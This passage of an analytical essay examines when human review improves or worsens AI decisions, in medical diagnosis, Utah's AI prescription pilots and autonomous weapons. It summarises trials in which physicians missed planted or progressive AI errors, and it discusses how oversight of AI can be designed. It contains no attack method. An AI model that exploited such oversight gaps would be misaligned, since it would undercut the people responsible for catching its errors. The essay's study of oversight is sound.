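Newer studies show the same overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The human checks on the agents' work were also small. Medical Economics also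 cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone.

These averages cover very different experiments. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, so the averages are evidence about that arrangement more than about teamwork in general. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their data can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

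### The arithmetic of a reviewer

A little algebra shows how a competent reviewer can make a good machine worse. Suppose the machine is right with probability *p*. A person checks every answer, corrects a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right answers. Accuracy after review is then

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of a machine's errors and overturns 5 per cent of its right answers. A machine that is right 80 per cent of the time makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer fixes 80 of them and spoils 40 of the 800 right answers, so accuracy rises to 84 per cent. A machine that is right 95 per cent of the time makes only 50 errors. The same reviewer fixes 20 of them and spoils an average of 47.5 of the 950 right answers, so accuracy falls to 92.25 per cent. The reviewer now lowers accuracy because there are fewer errors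 to fix and more right answers to spoil.

The two effects cancel when the machine's error rate is *f*/(*c* + *f*), which here is 0.05/0.45, or about 11 per cent. Below that rate the reviewer lowers accuracy.

The calculation so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. If correcting an error does *w* times as much good as a wrongful override does harm, the reviewer is worth having when *w* is greater than *pf*/((1 − *p*)*c*). For the machine that is right 95 per cent of the time, that threshold is 0.0475/0.02, or about 2.4.

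| Machine alone | After review | Review pays if a corrected error matters more than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 0.5 times a wrongful override |
| 95% | 92.25% | 2.4 times |
| 99% | 94.45% | 12.4 times |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 125 times |

A caterer might use software that labels meals as safe or unsafe for people with nut allergies. A reviewer who catches a peanut curry labelled safe may save a life, whereas wrongly rejecting a safe meal means that someone eats something else, so a ratio of 2.4, or even 125, is easy to reach. But the reviewer might mostly correct harmless errors and miss the dangerous ones, or might mark a dangerous meal as safe. The caterer has to weigh the errors that the reviewer actually corrects and introduces, and can't learn these from the machine's average accuracy.

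Average accuracy is no guide to *c* and *f* either. The AI was equally accurate on hotel reviews and birds, yet people lowered its score on the reviews and raised it from 73 to 90 per cent on the birds. To do that, they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors on the birds. *c* and *f* also change as the machine improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may lower *c* further. But a reviewer who learns to overrule the machine only when very sure will have a lower *f*. If *f* falls to 0.5 per cent while *c* stays at 40 per cent, the break-even error rate drops from 11 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

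Whether review helps also depends on where the errors are. Suppose the machine that is right 95 per cent of the time can flag the 100 cases in every 1,000 about which it is least certain, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. If the original reviewer checked only the flagged cases, they would fix 12 errors and spoil 3.5 right answers on average, which would raise accuracy to 95.85 per cent. Checking all 1,000 would lower it to 92.25 per cent.

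## Medicine: whether a doctor should check the machine

In medicine, software may suggest a diagnosis or a drug, but a doctor usually makes the final decision. The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the US, calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist a physician's judgement. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, says AI should "complement and not supplant the logic and decision making of physicians", as quoted in Medical Economics.

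The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) described this judgement more concretely when it objected to software that renews prescriptions. It wrote that every renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient, which means adjusting the dose, looking for side effects and new drug interactions, and checking that the medicine still works. Without this, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years. Doctors also claim to know the whole patient. For instance, they may know that a man whose blood pressure has risen has just lost his wife and stopped taking his pills. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, says the ideal is to combine AI's efficiency with human judgement and awareness of context. But it warns that this relies on people reviewing the output well and consistently, which they don't always do.

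### Diagnosis without a doctor

Brodeur and colleagues published a comparison in *Science* in April 2026 that used real emergency-room cases. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports that they gave the cases to OpenAI's o1-preview and to two attending physicians, who are fully qualified doctors. The researchers left the health records unedited, whereas earlier studies had tidied them up. Two other attending physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI, and the model scored higher. Two doctors are a small comparison group, but the model was already old by 2026. Brodeur added that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can harm patients.

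Microsoft tested a system called MAI-DxO on cases that require the solver to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. In an early version of the study, with 56 difficult cases, the system was right about four times as often as physicians and spent 19.1 per cent less per case, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a larger study, published in *Science* in October 2026 and described by Microsoft AI in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, generalist physicians could use reference materials. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

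The second pair of figures is more useful for deciding who should have the final say in an ordinary hospital, because the journal's cases are unusually puzzling and a generalist would normally send such patients to a specialist. The gap was 47 points on the journal's cases and still 33 points on the typical ones.

### What a written case leaves out

Nearly all the evidence that AI outperforms doctors comes from written or simulated cases. Before a model can solve a written case, someone has to describe the patient in writing. That person decides that the rash matters and the patient's holiday doesn't, which is part of a doctor's job. Even the unedited emergency records contained what clinicians had noticed when they examined the patients. A real patient may mention chest pain only when leaving the room, or give a chatbot a different account than they give a nurse. The exchange of information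 between a model and its user is a known point of failure, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

Simulated cases also usually stop at the diagnosis or the treatment plan. They don't show whether the patient took the medicine, or whether the doctor noticed a week later that the diagnosis was wrong. Many medical decisions are tied to physical work, such as surgery or delivering a baby, that robots can't yet do alone.

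The tests are therefore strong evidence against the claim that machines cannot reason about a medical case, but weaker evidence about whether they know the whole patient. Many doctors don't know the whole patient either. A doctor on a night shift who met the patient ten minutes ago relies mostly on the same record that the software uses. If knowing the whole patient justifies having the final say, the case is stronger for a family doctor who has treated the patient for twenty years than for whoever is on duty.

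### The argument for taking the doctor out

In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that a doctor's supervision may soon make some care worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, claims that AI alone now beats doctors alone at five mental tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. It also claims that when a machine is better by itself, adding a person to correct its errors tends to lower performance. Emanuel and colleagues expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

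They support the first step with several comparisons. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges rated Google's system AMIE favourably for how well it drew out patients' complaints 97 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the doctors it competed with. AMIE also prescribed appropriate treatment in 90 per cent of cases, against 37 per cent for primary care physicians. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302.

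One of their examples, a 2023 randomised trial, involved real patients. Half of the people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose within 15 days. When doctors adjusted the dose, the median was more than 56 days. Adjusting insulin is a narrow task with frequent measurements and a clear target, so the result supports automating similar tasks more than it supports automating diagnosis.

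For the second step, Emanuel and colleagues rely on the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues and on studies of doctors. In a 2024 trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it scored 76 per cent. Emanuel and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people often override advice from software even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are. About three-quarters of the studies on the subject found this tendency, which is strongest among experts. The second is that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it.

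Doctors can also trust the software too much. Angelo describes a study in which 67 per cent of the physicians who had first recommended against a treatment changed their minds after AI suggested giving it. A hospital that trains its doctors to trust the software more may solve the problem of too little trust but make this one worse.

The essay concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulations, that models still behave unpredictably when testers try to trip them up, and that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features. It also concedes that radiology is an exception to its argument, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Emanuel and colleagues set aside an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, but the 92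 against 76 per cent result also comes from an old model.

Two of the four have a financial stake in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a good reason to look at evidence they didn't choose, though it doesn't refute the argument.

A short article in one of the BMJ's journals, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), had raised the same question in May and answered it more cautiously. It accepts that on complex reasoning, AI alone can outperform doctors who use the same AI, but it compares the tests that show this to licensing exams, which isolate one part of the job. It calls for trials with patients in live clinics. It points out that many of the doctors in the studies had never used advanced generative AI, so their poor results may partly reflect inexperience.

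### Does the doctor help?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, March 2026), tested whether doctors and AI would do better together if they were combined in a better way. Some of the researchers had worked on the 2024 trial, and they reused its written cases. The 70 US physicians who took part had an hour to work through up to six cases. Graders who didn't know how each answer had been produced marked the reasoning, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

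One group of physicians saw an analysis by a customised GPT-4 before giving their own. The other group first answered with conventional resources, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. In both groups, the software displayed a list of where the physician's and the AI's opinions agreed and disagreed, a critique of each diagnosis and a prompt for discussion. The group that answered first scored 75 per cent with conventional resources and 82 per cent after consulting the AI. The group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent. A little of the gain from 75 to 82 per cent may come from looking at a case twice.

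In the 2024 trial, plain GPT-4 had made no significant difference to physicians' scores. The AI alone scored similarly in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the improvement. This weakens the second step of the *JAMA* argument, because the harm done by a doctor evidently depends on how the doctor and the AI work together. But their trial doesn't show that doctors added anything to the AI. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, slightly above both groups, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A hospital could read the result as a reason to give doctors AI, or as a sign that it could leave the doctors out.

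The averages don't show that the second opinion sometimes made decisions worse. On the diagnosis and the next steps, which would directly affect a patient, it raised the score in 52 of 146 cases and lowered it in 12.

The physicians also influenced the AI. The software was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it had access to the physician's answer when the physician went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. So a clinic that wants an independent second opinion from AI has to keep the physician's opinion out of the prompt.

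In that trial the AI was usually right. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when it is wrong, in a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent, while the group with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent. If the planted errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 23 percentage points on the cases where they appeared.

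A November 2026 trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice an AI going wrong over time. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. Only six volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

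These figures support both sides. When the AI was right nine times in ten, the physicians who used it were right only about eight times in ten, as Emanuel and colleagues would predict. When it was always wrong, the physicians still got more than half the answers right. Their review therefore lowered accuracy by about 9 points when the AI worked and raised it by about 58 when the AI failed completely. If those were the only two possible states, review would raise average accuracy only if the AI was in the failed state more than about 13 per cent of the time. Noticing the failure and switching the AI off would be much better, but most of these physicians didn't notice it.

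A common remedy is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In the heart-sound trial this didn't help, and in the final stage the doctors who committed first did worse than those who saw the AI's answer first (52 against 65 per cent). The trial tested one skill in a laboratory, 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so suddenly. Even so, the result raises doubts about hospitals relying on a doctor's independent first impression as the safeguard.

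The researchers suggest that the organisation should watch for malfunctions, because it can see patterns across thousands of decisions. A cardiology department, for example, could compare the AI's readings with later ultrasound scans, and would soon discover that the readings had become useless. Humans would still oversee the AI, but nobody would have to approve each reading. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary that argues instead for repairing the individual doctor's role. It lists four conditions for useful oversight: the doctor must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. The heart-sound trial suggests a fifth condition, that the doctor has some way of finding out when the system is wrong.

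### Losing the skill

The doctors studied so far all learned their trade without AI. The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, when the centres used AI for some examinations, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations done without it.

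The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. But if the effect is real, it appeared within months and among experienced doctors. It also complicates the *JAMA* argument. Deskilling makes doctors worse reviewers, which is a reason to stop relying on review, but it also makes them worse substitutes when the software is down or turns out to be faulty. Removing doctors from the task altogether would presumably speed up the loss of skill. A hospital that wants them as a fallback has to keep them in practice, for instance by having them regularly do some examinations unaided.

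### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions with less and less supervision. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the state and the telehealth company Doctronic signed it in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for a year, and the service started in January 2026.

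A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a prescription database, then asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the medicine is working. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

Doctronic and the medical board disagreed about whether renewing prescriptions needs judgement. The company's proposal said that clinicians often renew them without contacting the patient, or by asking a standard set of questions. The board said that every renewal requires clinical decision-making. Both may be right, since the board was describing how doctors should handle renewals and the company was describing how they often do. Software that asks about side effects every time may be more careful than a busy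 doctor who simply clicks "approve", even if the software has no judgement.

Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter of 20 April 2026, which called for the state to suspend the programme immediately. They complained that the state had told them about it only after it was running. Officials refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. This answered the board's worry about that month's patients but not its worry about later phases, because the pilot was meant to find out whether the state could stop requiring that review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected in May that human review in such pilots would become "episodic rather than continuous".

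Doctors were still reviewing every order in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), although some press reports, including Angelo's in May, had described the system as already prescribing without a doctor in the loop. Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recorded no serious safety incidents in its update after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the software and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the possible harm as minor to moderate. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user could exploit, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

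The state then made the conditions stricter. Under the original agreement, Doctronic could leave the first phase after 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions, so a good record with blood-pressure pills no longer counts towards antidepressants. The state also removed two drugs from the approved list, including a treatment for irregular heartbeat.

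By October 2026 the experiment had grown to include pilots by Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health, and two large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Nolla's pilot goes beyond renewals. Its software diagnoses acne from a questionnaire and a face scan and issues the first prescription. It may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and it must turn away or refer children, pregnant patients and severe cases. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages of review, which resemble Doctronic's.

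| Doctor's role | Doctronic renewals (original terms) | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves before issue | One doctor, first 250 patients | Two doctors independently, first 100 patients |
| Reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Reviews a sample | 5–10% a month | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, Nolla must show 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. Such specific conditions for removing a human role are rare, but they are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. If none of 100 patients suffers a serious event, the true rate could still be almost 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.97 to the power 100 is about 0.05). Two doctors also approve every prescription at this stage, so a clean record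 shows only that the software is safe when doctors check it.

Agreement with doctors is also an odd target for a machine that might be better than they are, because a system that caught interactions the doctors missed would lose points for it. Nolla's use of two independent reviewers partly solves this, since the state can compare the software's rate of agreement with a doctor to the doctors' rate of agreement with each other. Someone then has to examine the disagreements and work out who was right.

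When the software begins issuing prescriptions directly, each one will still carry a doctor's name. On its website, the state presents this as a guarantee that every order has an accountable practitioner, and describes the licensing standards for these practitioners as "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the state promises not to discipline the company's doctors for relying on the AI when they only lend their names as prescribers and have no direct contact with the patient. That promise is hard to reconcile with the website's claims. Patients keep their right to sue, so the name may serve a legal purpose, but in most cases the named doctor will have made no decision about the patient.

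### Federal rules

US rules for clinical software depend partly on whether a health professional can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly doesn't qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relaxed its approach slightly in guidance revised in January 2026. It will generally not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions.

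The legal test is thus whether a doctor *can* check the software. The trials with planted errors and failing heart-sound readings suggest that a doctor who can check it will often miss the mistakes anyway. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization rely on the same safeguard, recommending that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them (BMJ, 2026).

When software renews a prescription by itself, no doctor checks the decision, which would seem to bring the software under the FDA's device rules. Some experts believe Doctronic's AI already falls under those rules. The company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, and its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*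 (2026).

In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that regulators such as the FDA should test how medical AI performs with minimal supervision by clinicians, and that experts should then audit random samples once it is in use. His concern is places with too few doctors, where requiring expert review may leave patients with no care at all. In rural Utah, where some counties have no primary care provider, patients may run out of pills if an AI can't renew their prescriptions unsupervised.

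## Weapons: from "machines cannot tell civilians apart" to "machines must not decide"

The dispute is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. The claim that machines lack judgement is harder to test in war than in medicine or chess, because the enemy tries to fool the weapon and nobody may ever establish who died in a strike. A hospital can check an AI's diagnoses against what later happens to the patients, who want it to be right.

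### Two legal tests

Critics said that machines would fail two tests in international humanitarian law, the law of war. The first is *distinction*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes as distinguishing civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives. An attacker may aim only at the second group. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries troops, but not once it has returned to purely civilian use. The bus may look the same from the air in both cases, so a weapon that recognises buses perfectly can still attack one unlawfully.

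The second test, *proportionality*, forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a truck full of shells is parked outside a block of flats, and a strike would probably kill four residents. If the enemy has hundreds of such trucks and no offensive planned, those deaths may be excessive. If the shells are for an assault that begins in an hour, the same strike may be lawful. The attacker has to know what the shells are for, then weigh lives against military advantage, though there is no common unit for the two. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time.

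### The capability case and its critics

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, an influential early report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. They argued that telling a fighter from a civilian often means reading people's intentions. In one example, a frightened mother runs after her two children near a soldier, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier can understand her fear and the children's game, while a robot might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it. The two groups also argued that proportionality needs human judgement, and that robots would lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians.

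A permanent ban on these grounds needs the "never" version of step 2, that machines lack the faculty and always will. Much of the evidence in *Losing Humanity* concerned the technology of 2012. A current AI model might well recognise the toy guns in clear video, while a soldier looking through smoke from 400 metres away might mistake them for real ones.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already argued that robots only need to be better than the soldiers they replace. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he pointed out that a robot does not have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire while a target is uncertain. It also feels no fear or desire for revenge. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

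"Better than soldiers" can be a low standard, however. Suppose 20 fighters are hiding among 980 civilians, and a weapon that scans everyone identifies 95 per cent of the fighters but mistakes 1 per cent of the civilians for fighters. It will target 19 fighters and about 10 civilians, so about a third of its targets will be civilians. Soldiers who mistake 3 per cent of the civilians for fighters would target about 29 civilians, so the weapon is a large improvement. But if the army then uses the weapon in four times as many places, because it no longer risks its own troops, the weapon will target about 39 civilians in all, more than the soldiers would have.

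In a 2014 article on autonomous weapons, Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, argued that a machine could in principle make every judgement the targeting rules require, provided that lawyers can state the criteria clearly enough. He thought clearer criteria for proportionality would help human commanders too. But he saw a practical difficulty, because military advantage changes constantly with both sides' plans. In the example of the truck, somebody would have to tell the weapon about the assault.

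Distinction can also be read as a duty of the attacker rather than an ability the weapon must have. A rifle can't tell a soldier from a child, but this doesn't make rifles illegal. On this reading, a commander can obey the rule by sending an autonomous weapon only to places where everything it might attack is a lawful target. The ICRC (2026) notes that armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. Step 1 fails for those uses, since the weapon only has to recognise, for example, a warship. Using such a weapon in a town is much harder to defend, and the ICRC warns that armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and against what.

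Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, criticised step 3, the claim that people have the missing faculty and will use it. In his 2023 article *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argued that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is immune to fear and anger. Decades of psychological research, he wrote, show that no such person exists. In 1988, for example, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's own system had recorded it climbing.

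Heller concluded that it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons obey the law better than soldiers do. The public has little evidence to check this forecast against. The Pentagon has disclosed little about specific weapons or how it applies its policy to them, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Good results on a test range also may not predict how a weapon will perform against an enemy who has learned what its software looks for.

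Requiring a person to approve each strike does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement. In 2003 an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its operators had about a minute to decide and fired, killing the jet's two airmen. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza, mainly checking that the target was male. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database and that analysts examined each target independently.

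According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school during the 2026 war with Iran because its records listed the school as a military facility, reportedly due to out-of-date data. Whatever part AI played, an officer who saw only the same record would have had no way to notice the mistake, so a recent photograph would have helped more than better judgement.

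### Objections that lapse and objections that don't

An objection to autonomous weapons is *contingent* if it would no longer apply once the technology had improved enough, and *intrinsic* if it still would. One test is whether the objection would apply to a weapon that made fewer unlawful attacks than the best soldiers in every setting. The example of the toy guns would no longer be a reason to ban such a weapon, but someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person would still object to it.

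The intrinsic objection is older than *Losing Humanity*. In 2010 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which academics had founded the year before, held a workshop in Berlin. The resulting Berlin Statement called it unacceptable for machines to control or decide on the use of force in war. This objection didn't depend on how accurate the machines were, so later progress in AI can't refute it. But the principle alone gives no reason for people to accept it if they don't already share it.

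Some objections depend on how governments behave. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes it "easier to kill people", and therefore easier to go to war. Better technology would not remove this objection, because a reliable weapon that spares its owner's troops may be more tempting to use than an unreliable one. The objection isn't intrinsic either, because it would no longer apply if governments were just as reluctant to fight with machines.

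Political leaders now often state the intrinsic objection. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called machines that take lives without human control and judgement "morally repugnant" (Al-Monitor, 2026). In August 2026, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", which they defined as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*).

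The legal case that the ICRC made in the same month depends largely on facts that could change. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, for instance by killing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police might use such weapons and that armed groups might acquire them. A machine that reliably recognised surrender would weaken the first reason but not the other two. The ICRC nonetheless proposes an absolute ban, "in all circumstances", on weapons designed or used so that the presence, proximity or contact of a person triggers them. An absolute rule can be sensible even if the reasons for it could change, because inspectors can check whether a weapon targets people more easily than whether it does so well enough.

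### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

The best-known defence of the intrinsic objection is based on human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, warned the Human Rights Council in 2013 that handing the decision to machines removes the moment of deliberation before a killing. The dignity argument is that nobody should die unless a person has considered whether that death is justified. An autonomous weapon matches a target to a profile of sensor readings, without anyone considering that particular target. On this view, even a lawful killing by such a weapon wrongs the victim, because it treats a person as an object.

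If dignity requires someone to think about each victim, much ordinary warfare seems to be wrong. An artillery crew shelling a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it, and a bomber's crew may never see the people they kill. A drone pilot who watches one man for hours before firing would respect dignity better than a gunner does. Some pacifists might accept that most killing at a distance is wrong, but the governments asking for a treaty do not.

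A defender could require only that a person decide to attack a particular group of people in a particular place. The artillery crew's commander does that, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to attack everyone in the same trench for the next ten minutes seems to do it too. The weaker requirement rules out a weapon that roams a province for a month searching for anyone who fits a profile. It also rules out the anti-personnel mine, which kills whoever steps on it. So this form of the argument limits the area and period that one human decision may cover, but it doesn't forbid every weapon that selects its own targets.

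The dignity argument is also harder to defend if machines kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, an assault by soldiers would kill 100 residents, while an equally effective assault by machines would kill 40. If nobody knows who would die, using machines lowers each resident's risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Residents who mainly want to survive would choose the machines, so it would be odd to send soldiers, the more dangerous option, to protect those residents' dignity.

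A defender can reply that dignity limits what an attacker may do, whatever the potential victims would prefer. Many people accept limits of this kind, such as the rule that doctors must not experiment on unwilling patients, even if the results would save more people than the experiments would kill. The reply is coherent, but in this example following it means 60 more deaths. The dignity argument is more attractive when soldiers and machines are about equally accurate, since following it then leads to few extra deaths.

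Some versions of the argument also contain a hidden claim about what machines lack. Heyns wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality". Morality, unlike mortality, may be an ability, and a machine that acquired it would escape half of the objection. In a 2015 article, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser compared autonomous weapons with a racist who joins a just war to kill people he hates. They thought that something is wrong with sending him, even if he obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, because he acts for the wrong reasons. They argued that a machine acts for no moral reasons at all. This objection survives any improvement in accuracy. It would lapse if machines could act for such reasons, but battlefield tests couldn't show whether they do.

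### Anthropic's "today"

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which also calls itself the Department of War, had insisted on contracts that permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them.

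This is a "not yet" argument, and Amodei treats it as one. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, which would help to remove its own objection. But Amodei's statement doesn't specify how reliable a weapon would have to be or who would judge, so neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic can easily show whether the condition has been met.

Amodei also wrote that, without proper oversight, these weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops "exhibit every day". Heller would object to that description of the troops. The weapon should be compared with the soldiers who would otherwise do the job, including when they are tired and frightened.

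Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on different grounds, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". He noted that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI could assemble these scattered records into a complete picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. More reliable AI would do this better, so progress makes the problem worse. The Pentagon could use test results to answer the objection to weapons, but not the objection to surveillance.

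The Pentagon had threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since the Pentagon would be treating the company as a danger and its product as essential. After he refused, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court.

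The refusal covered only weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. NOTUS reported that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams may have worked in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, which one would need to know to judge whether humans had a real role.

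On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that put pressure on other suppliers too. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy, and waivers may last no more than a year. A supplier that keeps acting on a "not yet" objection therefore risks losing its contracts.

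### What the rules ask of people

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012, the same month as *Losing Humanity*. The Department of Defense's 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09*, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not specify what level is appropriate. In 2018 the US government said at the UN talks in Geneva that the term was deliberately flexible and did not require manual control of the weapon. A commander who decides where, when and why to launch an autonomous weapon may therefore satisfy the directive without approving any individual target.

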